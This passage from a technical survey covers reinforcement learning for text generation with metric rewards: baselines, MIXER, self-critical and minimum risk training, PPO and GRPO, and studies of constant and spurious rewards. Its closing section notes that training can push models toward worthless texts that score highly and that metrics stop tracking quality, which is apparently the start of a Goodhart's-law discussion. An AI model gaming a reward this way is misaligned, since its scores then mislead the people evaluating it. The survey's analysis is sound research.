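$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\,b\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\big] = b\sum_y \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = b\,\nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = b\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

The first step uses the log-derivative identity in reverse, and the last follows because the probabilities always add up to 1. The proof requires that $b$ not depend on the sampled output, because otherwise $b$ could not move outside the sum, but $b$ may depend on the input or on the current state of the model.

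Subtracting a baseline leaves the average estimate unchanged but brings single estimates much closer to it. With a baseline of 0.34 in the three-headline example, drawing the worst headline gives (−0.070, 0.042, 0.028), which now correctly lowers that headline's probability. The total variance of the estimate, summed over the three numbers, falls from 0.108 to 0.010. A constant part of the reward doesn't help distinguish better outputs from worse ones, but it adds noise because it multiplies a gradient that changes from sample to sample. If all the scores lay between 0.90 and 0.92, nearly all of the raw reward would be constant and would only add noise.

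The table shows the effect on four outputs for the same input. The baseline is their mean score, 0.25. The last column gives the group-normalised advantage, which is the score minus the baseline, divided by the standard deviation of the four scores, 0.112.

| Score (raw reward) | Score minus mean | Group-normalised advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −0.15 | −1.34 |
| 0.20 | −0.05 | −0.45 |
| 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
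| 0.40 | 0.15 | 1.34 |

With raw rewards, training pushes all four outputs up. With either of the other weights, it pushes two up and two down.

The difference also shows in real training. In *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021) took a German-to-English model trained on WMT data and adapted it to talks, using only the BLEU scores of its own samples as rewards. Training with raw rewards raised the model from 19.74 to 22.34 BLEU, while subtracting a running average of past rewards raised it to 24.31. Rescaling the rewards in each batch to between −0.5 and 0.5 gave 23.23, so part of the benefit probably comes just from allowing negative rewards.

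### Minimum error rate training

Researchers tuned translation systems on automatic metrics well before neural translation. The statistical systems of the 2000s scored each candidate translation with a weighted sum of features, such as the probability of its phrases and its fluency under a language model. Developers built the phrase tables from as many as tens of millions of sentence pairs, then tuned the weights on about a thousand separate pairs (Neubig and Watanabe, 2016, *Optimization for Statistical Machine Translation*).

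*Minimum Error Rate Training in Statistical Machine Translation* (Och, 2003) introduced the method that came to dominate this tuning step. The system lists its best few translations of each sentence, and the program then varies the weights along one direction at a time, without using a gradient. Along each direction, the system's score for each candidate is a linear function of the step size $\gamma$. If candidate A scores 3 at every step size and candidate B scores $2 + \gamma$, the system picks A when $\gamma$ is below 1 and B when it is above. BLEU can change only where the two scores cross, so the program can find the best step exactly by computing BLEU once on each side. It then translates the sentences again with the new weights, adds any new candidates to the lists, and repeats until none appear.

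The method uses lists of top candidates instead of random samples, so it has no sampling noise and doesn't need a baseline to reduce it. Most of the computing time goes into translating the tuning set repeatedly. But the search tends to be reliable for only a few dozen weights. Neural networks have millions, so they need a gradient to adjust every parameter at once.

### MIXER

MIXER, the 2015 algorithm of Ranzato and colleagues, samples one output per input and subtracts a baseline from its reward. The baseline comes from a small linear model, which uses the network's internal state before each word to predict the reward that the finished text will get. This model is trained to minimise the squared difference between the predicted and actual reward, and it adds little computation.

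Most of the algorithm deals with where training starts. With a vocabulary of about 10,000 words, an untrained model chooses among nearly all of them at every step, whereas after cross-entropy training it chooses among roughly 50. Nearly all texts from an untrained model score zero, so training has almost no differences in score to learn from. Ranzato and colleagues could not get plain REINFORCE to converge in a reasonable time from a random start. Kiegeland and Kreutzer expect every policy gradient method for translation to fail from scratch for this reason.

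MIXER therefore begins with ordinary cross-entropy training. It then trains the last two or three words of each text with REINFORCE and the rest with cross-entropy, and moves the boundary back a few words at a time until REINFORCE covers the whole text. This schedule needs tuning for every task. It may not always be necessary, because Rennie and colleagues later got equal or better captions by switching whole captions to REINFORCE at once after cross-entropy training.

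The table compares MIXER with cross-entropy training and with Data as Demonstrator, which feeds the model some of its own words during training but still uses the reference word as the target.

| Training method | Headlines (ROUGE-2) | Translation (BLEU) | Captions (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 13.01 | 17.74 | 27.8 |
| Data as Demonstrator | 12.18 | 20.12 | 28.16 |
| MIXER | 16.22 | 20.73 | 29.16 |

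MIXER did best on all three tasks, but on translation Data as Demonstrator achieved about four-fifths of MIXER's gain without using a metric in training. Much of MIXER's improvement on translation may therefore come from practice on the model's own text. The ROUGE reward looks much more important on headlines, where Data as Demonstrator lowered the score. Data as Demonstrator's targets can also stop making sense. If the reference is "I took a long walk" and the model has written "I took a walk", the next target is "walk" again.

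### Self-critical training

A learned baseline can be wrong, and it has to be updated as the model changes. Rennie and colleagues instead used the score of the model's greedy-decoded caption as the baseline. If that caption scores 0.28, the four samples in the earlier example get weights of −0.18, −0.08, 0.02 and 0.12. The finished system also uses greedy decoding, so training reinforces a sample only if it scores higher than the system's current output. The method needs only one sample per image and no second network, but it must also generate and score the greedy caption.

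The choice of baseline made a modest difference. Averaged over four runs with the same network, REINFORCE without a baseline reached a CIDEr score of 110.4, a learned baseline 113.2 and the greedy baseline 113.8. The greedy baseline generally gave less noisy gradients, except during the first pass through the training data, when most sampled captions scored far below the greedy one.

Four attention models, trained this way and combined, set the record score of 114.7 on the MSCOCO server. Some of their ten-point lead over the previous best could come from the models themselves, since the earlier system was different. On a separate test set, a similar group of four models scored 106.5 after cross-entropy training and 115.2 after self-critical training, so with the models held fixed, the new training added nearly nine points.

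Rennie and colleagues also trained one network on each of four metrics in turn. One of these, METEOR, counts synonyms and different forms of the same word as matches.

| Score on | Cross-entropy only | Trained on CIDEr | Trained on BLEU | Trained on ROUGE-L | Trained on METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIDEr | 90.9 | 106.3 | 94.4 | 97.7 | 80.5 |
| BLEU-4 | 28.6 | 31.9 | 33.2 | 31.6 | 25.3 |
| ROUGE-L | 52.3 | 54.3 | 53.9 | 55.4 | 51.3 |
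| METEOR | 24.1 | 25.5 | 24.6 | 24.5 | 25.9 |

Each metric was highest for the model trained on it. Training on CIDEr also raised the other three considerably, and training on mixtures of metrics gave no better overall result. Training on METEOR raised METEOR by 1.8 points, only slightly more than training on CIDEr did, and lowered the other three metrics, with CIDEr falling by more than ten points. A higher score on the target metric is weak evidence of better captions unless other metrics rise as well.

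Training on samples also reduces the need for search when the model is in use. Beam search keeps several partial texts at each step instead of one, which usually finds a more probable text but takes longer. It raised the cross-entropy model's CIDEr score from 90.9 to 94.0, but the CIDEr-trained model scored 106.3 with or without it.

### Minimum risk training

Minimum risk training compares many outputs for the same input. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2015), in *Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation*, sampled up to 100 translations of each sentence, removed duplicates and added the reference. They treated the resulting set $S$ as if it contained every possible translation and gave its members new probabilities:

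$$Q(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)^{\alpha}}{\sum_{y' \in S} \pi_\theta(y' \mid x)^{\alpha}}$$

Training then raises the average score under $Q$, which the program can compute exactly because the set is small. Differentiating that average gives

$$\nabla_\theta \sum_{y\in S} Q(y \mid x)\, r(y) = \alpha \sum_{y \in S} Q(y \mid x)\,\big(r(y) - \bar r\,\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x), \qquad \bar r = \sum_{y\in S} Q(y \mid x)\, r(y)$$

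The average score of the set, $\bar r$, appears automatically as a baseline because the probabilities in $Q$ must sum to 1, so one translation can gain probability only if others lose it.

The exponent $\alpha$ controls how much the model's probabilities affect the weight of each translation. Shen and colleagues found that 0.005 worked well and that 0.1 lowered BLEU dramatically. At 0.005, a translation a million times more probable than another gets only about 7 per cent more weight, so the method weights the translations in the set almost equally. The weighted average score is then no longer the expected score under the policy, so its gradient is a biased estimate of the true one. A common form of the method provably does not find the policy with the highest expected reward.

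Minimum risk training worked despite the bias. On Chinese-to-English translation, BLEU rose by up to 7.2 points, from 33.73 to 40.93 on one test set. The gains were much smaller for English to French, from 29.88 to 31.30, and for English to German, from 16.45 to 18.02. Shen and colleagues suggest that Chinese gained more because it is more distant from English, and because each Chinese sentence had four references instead of one. Two people compared 100 pairs of Chinese-to-English translations without knowing which system had produced which. One preferred minimum risk training in 54 per cent of cases and cross-entropy training in 22 per cent, and the other preferred them in 53 and 25 per cent. The test was small, but it is direct evidence that readers noticed an improvement.

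Training on a metric was not always the best way to improve it. Shen and colleagues also trained on translation edit rate (TER), which measures how many edits it takes to turn an output into the reference, so lower is better. This reduced TER from 60.85 to 53.83, but training on BLEU reduced it slightly more, to 53.48. They suspect this happened because the reward scores single sentences, while the final evaluation scores the whole test set.

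On a cluster of 20 GPUs, minimum risk training processed 13,000 batches an hour, compared with 20,000 for cross-entropy training. It also needed about 30 hours on top of the 20 that cross-entropy training took to reach its best score. A version that needs less computation can still work well. In their adaptation experiment, Kiegeland and Kreutzer used only five samples, left out the reference, and reached 26.98 BLEU, compared with 24.31 for one sample with an average-reward baseline and 28.25 for ordinary training on reference translations.

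### Actor-critic methods

The methods so far give a whole output one score. Bahdanau, Brakel and colleagues (2016), in *An Actor-Critic Algorithm for Sequence Prediction*, trained a second network, the critic, to judge individual words. For each word $a$ that the policy, or actor, could write next, the critic estimates a value $\hat Q$, the further reward to expect if the actor writes that word and then continues as usual. The gradient is then

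$$\nabla_\theta J \approx \sum_{t=1}^{T} \sum_{a} \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})\; \hat Q(a;\, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

The inner sum covers the whole vocabulary, so one sampled text also trains the model on words that were not sampled. If the actor's text begins with "greece warns", the critic still assigns a value to "greece risks", and training can make "risks" more probable. The formula needs no explicit baseline, because adding a constant to all the values at a step does not change the gradient. The estimate has less variance than REINFORCE, but it is biased whenever the critic is wrong.

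Bahdanau and colleagues give the critic the reference as an extra input to help it predict values. The actor does not receive the reference. This is possible because the finished system does not use the critic. They train the critic with temporal-difference learning, in which the target for its prediction at each word is the reward received there plus the value it predicts after that word.

Actor-critic training requires a second network and is fragile because each network learns from the other's output. Bahdanau and colleagues computed the critic's targets with a slowly updated copy of the critic, and training failed without the slow updates. The critic also tended to assign very high values to words that the actor almost never produced. They added a penalty that pulls the values at each step towards their mean, and found it necessary for training to converge.

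On a small German-to-English dataset of 153,000 sentence pairs, greedy decoding scored 19.33 BLEU after cross-entropy training, 20.92 after REINFORCE with a simple learned baseline, and 21.66 after actor-critic training. REINFORCE using the critic only as a baseline scored highest, at 22.24. On a larger English-to-French dataset of 12 million pairs, actor-critic training scored 30.85, compared with 29.83 for REINFORCE with the critic as baseline and 29.33 for cross-entropy alone. Both reinforcement methods included some cross-entropy training on this dataset. Bahdanau and colleagues believe that REINFORCE's noisier gradients helped prevent overfitting on the small dataset, which would explain why it beat actor-critic training only there. With beam search, the actor-critic gain over cross-entropy on the larger dataset shrank from 1.5 points to 0.4, so search could provide much of the same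 benefit.

### PPO and GRPO

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm from 2017, became a standard choice for training large language models. It also trains a second network, called the value function, but this one makes a single prediction $V(s_t)$ for the text so far, $s_t$, instead of one for every possible next word. Cao, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *DRLC*, give the usual formula for a token's advantage, which plays the part of the reward minus the baseline:

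$$\hat A_t = \sum_{t'=t}^{T} (\gamma\lambda)^{t'-t}\,\big(r_{t'} + \gamma V(s_{t'+1}) - V(s_{t'})\big)$$

The bracket measures how much one token changed the expected final score. If the value function predicts a final score of 0.5 before the word "avoids" and 0.3 after it, and no reward has arrived yet, the bracket is −0.2 (with $\gamma = 1$). The discount factor $\gamma$ reduces the weight of later rewards, and $\lambda$ sets how much the sum relies on the value function. With both equal to 1, the sum equals the final score minus $V(s_t)$, which is REINFORCE with a learned baseline. A lower $\lambda$ reduces the variance but adds more of the value function's errors.

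PPO's other main feature is a limit on how far each batch can move the policy. Writing text is slow because the model produces one token at a time, so PPO takes several training steps on each batch of samples. After the first step, the samples come from a slightly outdated policy. PPO corrects for this with the ratio $\rho_t$ between a token's new probability and its probability when the model sampled it, and maximises

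$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t \hat A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)\Big]$$

The clip function limits the ratio to between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$. Suppose $\epsilon$ is 0.2 and the model sampled a token with probability 0.10. If the token's advantage is positive, the objective stops rising once the probability reaches 0.12, and if it is negative, once the probability falls to 0.08. Moving the probability further on this batch therefore doesn't improve the objective. The next batch starts from the new probability, so the policy can still drift far over a whole run, which is why developers usually add a KL penalty. PPO can work with one sample per input, but the main addition it requires is a value function, which is often as large as the policy.

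Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, does without the value function. It samples a group of $G$ outputs for each input and gives every token of output $i$ the same group-normalised advantage:

$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

GRPO is otherwise much like PPO, with the same clipping and usually a KL penalty. Chang and colleagues used it for their BLEU-trained models. GRPO saves the memory that a second large network would take up, but the metric has to score several outputs for every input. This scoring takes little compute with BLEU and more with a large learned metric.

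The group mean is not strictly a valid baseline, because it includes the score of the output it is subtracted from. This does little harm, because in a group of $G$ outputs, subtracting the group mean gives exactly $(G-1)/G$ times the result of subtracting the mean of the other outputs, which is a valid baseline. With four outputs, the gradient is a quarter smaller but points in the same direction.

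Luo (2020), in *A Better Variant of Self-Critical Sequence Training*, tested such a baseline on image captioning. Luo sampled five captions per image and compared each one's score with the mean score of the other four instead of with the greedy caption's score. The gradients were less noisy, and training was slightly faster because there was no greedy caption to generate. Averaged over five runs, CIDEr rose from 126.6 to 129.6 for a transformer, the design behind today's language models, and from 127.3 to 127.9 for an older network. The group has to be large enough, though. With only one other sample as the baseline, Luo got 122.1, slightly below the 122.7 from the greedy baseline.

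Dividing by the standard deviation has a larger side effect. Four outputs that score 0.250, 0.251, 0.252 and 0.253 get exactly the same advantages as the four that score 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40. Small differences in BLEU or ROUGE often reflect a harmless choice of words, but this step can make them count as much as a real difference in quality.

### Credit assignment

A single score for a whole text gives little information about which words raised or lowered it. This is called the credit assignment problem. For example, the headline "greece avoids bankruptcy without radical action" has a ROUGE-2 score of 0.6. If the group average is 0.4, GRPO makes every word of the headline more probable, including "avoids", which should be "risks". Training can still correct this over many samples, because headlines with "risks" score higher on average. Longer texts need more samples, because more words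 share one score.

A critic or value function addresses credit assignment by predicting how each word changes the final score. Rennie and colleagues tried a version that needs no second network. For each word in a sampled caption, the baseline was the score of a caption that kept the words before it and completed the rest by greedy decoding. This isolates the effect of that word and those after it, but it requires generating a new caption for every word, and it brought no significant gain on MSCOCO. Credit assignment may matter less for captions than for long summaries because captions are short.

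Another remedy is to use dense rewards, which arrive throughout the text instead of only at the end. Bahdanau and colleagues scored a translation after each word and rewarded that word with the change in score. These changes add up to the score of the full text, so the policy with the highest expected reward stays the same. The researchers report moderate gains from this method.

Word-by-word rewards can be negative even for a correct word. Against the reference "the cat sat on the mat", the fragment "the cat sat on" has a BLEU score of 0.607. Adding "a" lowers it to 0.548, and then adding "mat" lowers it to 0.537. The correct word "mat" gets a reward of −0.010 because the "a" before it prevents longer matches. The reward is still useful for comparison, since "dog" in the same place would get −0.039. The approach also requires a metric that gives sensible scores to unfinished text, which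 a classifier trained on complete sentences may not do.

Cao and colleagues used a language model to find the words responsible for a text's score. In one experiment, they trained GPT-2 to continue film reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier's score was the reward for the whole text. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 then marked positive and negative phrases, and each token in them got an extra reward of +1 if the phrase was positive or −1 if it was negative. Each token's total reward was a weighted sum of the classifier's reward and this extra one. On new prompts that normally led to negative text, 59.5 per cent of continuations were positive, compared with 43.1 per cent in published results for ordinary PPO. The text became slightly more repetitive, with the share of distinct word pairs falling from 0.80 to 0.76.

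Two things besides better credit assignment could explain the result. Unlike the changes in BLEU, these phrase rewards do not add up to the original score, so they change the objective. GPT-3.5 was also a much stronger model than GPT-2, and its marks could have transferred some of its knowledge of sentiment. Cao and colleagues partly addressed the second possibility by training a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to avoid toxic text, with the same model as both policy and critic. The chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts was 17.6 per cent before training, 10.2 per cent after ordinary PPO and 3.9 per cent with phrase rewards. Training with phrase rewards took about twice as long as ordinary PPO in that experiment and 2.3 times as long with GPT-3.5, so they must save many samples to be worth the extra time.

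## Whether the reward causes the improvement

When a model's BLEU score rises after training with BLEU as the reward, the reward may not be the cause, because reinforcement learning also changes a model in ways that do not depend on which outputs scored well. To separate these changes from the effect of the reward, researchers repeat the training with a reward that contains no information about quality.

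### The constant-reward experiment

Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019) ran this test on German-to-English translation in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*. They trained a transformer on WMT data, then continued training it on the same data with REINFORCE. The reward for each word was the average BLEU score of sampled completions of the sentence. This raised BLEU on the test set from 30.31 to 30.73. Repeating the training with a constant reward of 1 raised it to 30.72. Several other reward functions gave scores between 30.73 and 30.84, so the choice of reward hardly mattered.

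The proposed explanation is the peakiness effect. A trained model gives most of the probability to a few tokens, so sampling mostly draws those tokens, and a positive reward makes each drawn token more probable. The distribution therefore becomes more concentrated, or peakier, even if other tokens would have received a higher reward. In the BLEU-trained model, the average entropy of the next-token distribution, which measures how spread out it is, fell from 3.45 to 2.82.

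A two-token example shows how this can happen under a constant reward. Suppose a softmax computes the tokens' probabilities, 0.9 and 0.1, from two adjustable numbers called logits. With a reward of 1, each step raises the sampled token's logit by the step size times one minus that token's probability, and lowers the other logit by the same amount. The table uses a step size of 0.1.

| Sampled token | Chance | Change in the likely token's logit | Its new probability |
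|---|---|---|---|
| Likely | 0.9 | +0.01 | 0.902 |
| Unlikely | 0.1 | −0.09 | 0.883 |

The expected change is 0.9 × 0.01 − 0.1 × 0.09 = 0, as the theory requires for a constant reward. But on average, nine steps in ten push the likely token up slightly, while the tenth pushes it down nine times as far. Training rarely samples from the same context more than a few times, so in many contexts the large downward push never happens. With five samples, the chance of drawing the likely token every time is about 59 per cent.

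Most steps therefore make the distribution peakier, but entropy may not fall on average. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) showed that with two tokens and random rewards, average entropy falls if the likely token has a probability below 0.824 and rises if it has a higher one. The same threshold applies to the constant reward here, so at 0.9 the rare large steps raise entropy slightly more than the common small steps lower it. Real next-token distributions are often more spread out than this two-token distribution, which has an entropy of only 0.33. When Choshen and colleagues took one constant-reward step from each of 10,000 distributions over 30,715 tokens, average entropy fell from 2.9 to 2.85.

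It is less clear why a peakier model should get a higher BLEU score. If every distribution sharpens but the order of the tokens stays the same, greedy decoding produces the same translations. Beam search can produce different ones because it compares products of several probabilities, and sampling will draw fewer improbable words. To link peakiness to higher BLEU, Choshen and colleagues rely on earlier work on another kind of text generator, in which sharpening the distribution alone brought gains similar to those from reinforcement learning.

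### How far a word can rise

Choshen and colleagues also doubted that reinforcement learning could correct a model unless it was already nearly right. They simulated the choice of a single word, starting from a real translation model's next-word probabilities. The best word earned a reward of 2, the ten initially most probable words earned 1, and all others earned 0. The best word became the top choice within 100,000 steps only if it started in second place. From third or fourth place it did not reach the top, and from lower ranks it barely gained probability even after a million steps, which they estimated to be roughly the length of a real training run.

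In the real model, the reference word was already the top choice in about two thirds of contexts. In about one context in six, it ranked fourth or lower, which by the simulation's standard was too low for training to bring it to the top. The results of training with the BLEU reward fitted this pattern. More reference words ranked first and fewer ranked second, with little consistent change further down the top ten.

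The simulation is pessimistic in treating each context separately. In a real network, contexts share parameters, so a high reward for a word in one sentence can make that word more probable in similar sentences. The simulation is optimistic in using noise-free rewards and a step size about a thousand times the usual one.

The criticism extends to minimum risk training. Choshen and colleagues call the usual version contrastive, because the sampled outputs compete for weight. They constructed a case with three possible outputs and one parameter, $\theta$:

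| Output | Probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| a | $\theta$ | 1 |
| b | $2\theta^2$ | 0 |
| c | $1-\theta-2\theta^2$ | 0.5 |

The expected reward is $0.5 + 0.5\theta - \theta^2$, which is highest at $\theta = 0.25$. Contrastive training with two samples per step settles near 0.295 instead. Raising $\theta$ makes the good output $a$ more probable, but it also makes the worthless output $b$ more probable. When the sample contains only $a$ and $c$, the calculation leaves out the reward lost by making $b$ more probable, so it pushes $\theta$ too high.

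The example proves that the method does not maximise expected reward, but the loss here is tiny. The expected reward is 0.5605 at 0.295 and 0.5625 at the optimum. The peakiness effect of minimum risk training was also small in the simulations, so it is unlikely to explain the gains of up to 7.2 BLEU that Shen and colleagues reported.

### A reply from domain adaptation

Kiegeland and Kreutzer tested the claims by adapting a WMT-trained model to talks, where it had more to learn. The table gives their results with a beam size of five. The last two columns show how much training changed the average probability of the model's top token and of the correct reference token.

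| Training | BLEU | Top token | Reference token |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 20.35 | – | – |
| Constant reward | 20.35 | +0.521 | −0.123 |
| Plain policy gradient | 22.62 | +0.400 | +0.095 |
| Rescaled rewards | 23.50 | +0.397 | +0.098 |
| Average-reward baseline | 24.53 | +0.428 | +0.103 |
| Minimum risk training | 27.08 | +0.482 | +0.126 |

The constant reward produced the peakiest model but no gain in BLEU, and it made the reference token less probable. With the usual learning rate, the model's scores got worse during training. The reported score of 20.35 equals the starting model's, probably because validation selected the unchanged model. A learning rate ten times lower gave an average gain of only 0.09. Rescaling the BLEU rewards raised BLEU by almost a point over plain policy gradient without making the model any peakier.

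Kiegeland and Kreutzer also tried self-training, in which the model learns from its own translations of the new sentences without any scores. BLEU again stayed at 20.35, so training on the new sentences alone cannot explain the gains either. In this setting, the improvement depended on the information in the reward.

### Why the two studies disagree

The starting point explains much of the difference. Choshen and colleagues used reinforcement learning on data that their model had already learned from, so the reward could add little. Kiegeland and Kreutzer did the same and also saw small gains, with BLEU rising from 34.12 to 34.24 with plain policy gradient, 34.40 with an average-reward baseline and 34.68 with minimum risk training. Unlike Choshen and colleagues, they found no benefit from a constant reward, which gave 34.13. The gain of 0.41 that Choshen and colleagues found may therefore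 depend on details of the training setup.

The baseline also matters, because without one, BLEU training resembles training on a constant reward and never pushes a sample's probability down. Choshen and colleagues subtracted a constant from the reward to bring its expected value to zero, but their model then stopped learning. They took this as a sign that the BLEU scores were not driving the original gain. That conclusion is reasonable for their model, but a baseline clearly helped in the new domain.

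Exploration, or how varied the samples are, also affects which words can rise in rank. Kiegeland and Kreutzer controlled exploration with the temperature, a number that divides the logits before the softmax, so values above 1 flatten the distribution and values below 1 sharpen it. On familiar data, a temperature of 1.2 moved more reference tokens out of the lowest ranks, so words are not permanently stuck there. In the new domain, however, 1.2 lowered BLEU from 22.62 to 21.58 and 0.8 raised it to 23.82, presumably because the model's samples there were already poor without extra randomness. Minimum risk training gets more variety by comparing five samples per sentence, without making each sample less plausible.

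The peakiness effect is real, but it does not explain the larger gains. The constant-reward result is best taken as a reason to doubt that the reward causes small gains in models that already do well on the same kind of data.

### Random rewards in maths training

The dispute returned in 2025 with large language models that learn maths from an automatic check of their answers. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) replaced this check with random rewards while training Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model specialised in maths, with GRPO. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems, rose by 21.4 points from 49.4 per cent. Rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1 points, and rewarding selected wrong answers raised it by 24.1. The same spurious rewards brought little benefit or did harm in most models outside the Qwen family, including Llama and OLMo.

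Much of the gain came from a habit the model already had. Before training, it wrote Python code in 65 per cent of its answers, although it had no way to run the code. These answers were right more often than the others. Training with random rewards eventually raised the share of answers containing code to more than 95 per cent. Shao and colleagues produced a similar change without training by making every answer begin with "Let's solve this using Python", which raised accuracy from 49.4 to 64.4 per cent.

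The starting score of 49.4 per cent was also misleadingly low. According to *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up post, adding unrelated text to the prompt improved the score by 19.4 per cent over Qwen's default prompt. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, found that the model did much better without the standard chat template, and that much of the apparent gain from training only recovered the accuracy lost by using the template. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a model trained with reinforcement learning should at least beat the starting model when the starting model is given a good prompt.

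Researchers disagree about how a random reward can change a model's habits in a consistent direction. Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to clipping in GRPO. With a clipping limit of 20 per cent, a token with a probability of 0.50 can rise by 0.10, but one with a probability of 0.01 can rise by only 0.002. They argue that this favours habits the model already has, much like the peakiness effect. When they removed clipping, random rewards brought no reliable gain, though scores in single runs could still rise or fall by chance.

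Chen and colleagues reject this explanation. In their runs with the same model, clipping affected at most 0.2 per cent of tokens, and they calculate that its contribution was at least 17 times smaller than the rest of the update. This comparison is not decisive, because the rest of the update is random noise that tends to cancel out, while a small bias can build up. Their experiments are stronger evidence, because accuracy and entropy often rose together without clipping, so the model improved without concentrating its probability on fewer outputs. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found that random rewards could raise or lower accuracy considerably with PPO and GRPO, whereas simpler policy gradient methods left it flat.

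Chen and colleagues propose that strong models benefit because random rewards do them less damage. They measure damage as the push towards correct answers that training loses when random rewards replace correct rewards. The expected loss is 4 units if 8 of 16 answers are correct, and 3 units if 12 are correct. Both losses equal the entire push that correct rewards would have given, so random rewards provide no such push on average. The calculation helps explain why training is steadier for strong models, but not why they improve.

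Another possible cause is contamination, meaning that the test problems were in the model's original training data. When Wu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem, it completed the rest word for word in 54.6 per cent of cases, compared with 3.8 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B. Qwen completed none of the problems in a benchmark released after the model. When they trained Qwen on newly generated arithmetic problems, correct rewards brought steady gains, random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain, and rewarding only wrong answers quickly made the model worse. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces the retrieval of memorised answers to particular layers of the network.

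Random rewards sometimes help on new problems too, so contamination cannot be the whole explanation. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested random rewards on synthetic arithmetic problems, using versions of OLMo 2, a 7-billion-parameter model, saved at different stages of its original training. Random rewards raised accuracy by an average of 4.3 points for the version from the end of the first stage and 26.8 points for a version from early in the second, which used more high-quality and task-focused data. Four of the eight runs produced most of the 26.8-point gain, and across the twelve versions tested from the second stage, the average effect ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points.

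Mao and colleagues also trained an earlier and a later version of the model on identical answers with identical random rewards. When the later version had written the answers, it gained 13.7 points on average, while the earlier version gained 2.9. Since both versions trained on the same answers, the difference must come from the model itself rather than the quality of the answers.

The prompt also mattered. Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, and the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5 to 68.5 per cent. Without the instruction, no run exceeded 23 per cent. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) also found that the effect of spurious rewards depends on the training prompts.

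*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this work, describes the cause as unsettled, partly because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings. But most of the evidence suggests that random rewards bring out abilities a model already has. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) links the surprising results to tasks the model already does well. Llama, for instance, benefited from spurious rewards on only two of the tasks tested.

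### Controls for metric rewards

If a BLEU or ROUGE reward improves a model, an uninformative reward might have improved it too. A convincing experiment therefore needs a control run that changes only the reward and keeps the model, prompts and number of steps the same. Chang and colleagues, for example, included a random reward in their tests of BLEU.

The right control reward depends on the algorithm. A constant reward works for plain REINFORCE, but in GRPO every output's reward then equals the group average, so all advantages are zero and the reward has no effect on training. The same happens in self-critical training, because the sampled and greedy outputs get the same reward. These methods need a random reward. One good option is to shuffle the real metric scores among the outputs for each prompt, which keeps the spread of the rewards but breaks their link to quality.

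Random rewards can produce very different results from one run to the next, so one control run is not enough. Comparing the informative reward with the average of several control runs shows how much of the gain it added. In the experiment with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, correct rewards beat random ones by 7.7 points, which is a better measure of the correctness check's contribution than the full 29.1-point gain. Shao and colleagues also recommend testing several model families, since a result from Qwen alone may not carry over to others.

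Older studies often provide a weaker control by training the same model on different metrics. In the headline-generation experiments of Ranzato and colleagues and the image-captioning experiments of Rennie and colleagues, some rewards raised a metric that others lowered. A process that ignored the reward would have changed the models in the same way each time, so the choice of metric affected what they learned. But these comparisons cannot show how much of each gain a random reward would also have produced.

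## When the score rises and the text gets worse

Training a model to raise its score on a metric may not produce text that people like better, even if the metric agrees with human ratings. Such agreement is the usual argument for training on a metric. BLEU, for instance, had a correlation of 0.971 with human ratings of 16 German-to-English translation systems. The conclusion that people will prefer a system's translations after reinforcement learning raises its BLEU score also depends on three assumptions, each of which can be false even when the correlation is real.

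### What the correlation leaves open

Metrics usually don't rank single texts as well as they rank systems, though using them as rewards assumes they do. Random errors on single texts mainly slow training down, so this weakness alone wouldn't make the text worse.

The argument also depends on the correlation holding when the outputs change. Stiennon and colleagues checked this with pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. Both summaries in a pair came from the same model, so a metric could not do well by favouring the better model. Two of the models were trained only on summaries written by the posters, and the third was also trained on human preferences. The table shows how often, in per cent, each way of choosing the better summary agreed with a labeller.

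| Way of choosing | 1.3B model, references only | 6.7B model, references only | 6.7B model, human preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher ROUGE | 57.7 | 56.9 | 49.9 |
| Greater length | 54.4 | 56.9 | 55.8 |
| 6.7B reward model | 70.8 | 69.7 | 62.3 |
| Another labeller | 68.6 | 70.8 | 60.4 |

ROUGE was only a little better than guessing at predicting which summaries labellers preferred for the first two models, and no better than guessing for the third. The third model's summaries were harder to compare, since labellers also agreed with each other less often, but the reward model still comfortably beat chance, and so did picking the longer summary. The third model was not trained on ROUGE, so training could not have taught it to exploit the metric. ROUGE stopped being informative because the third model's summaries differed enough from the earlier ones.

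The remaining assumption is that training will not steer the model toward worthless texts that score highly. A few such texts barely change the metric's correlation with quality, which mostly reflects typical outputs. But training makes high-scoring outputs more probable, including these texts.

### Goodhart's law

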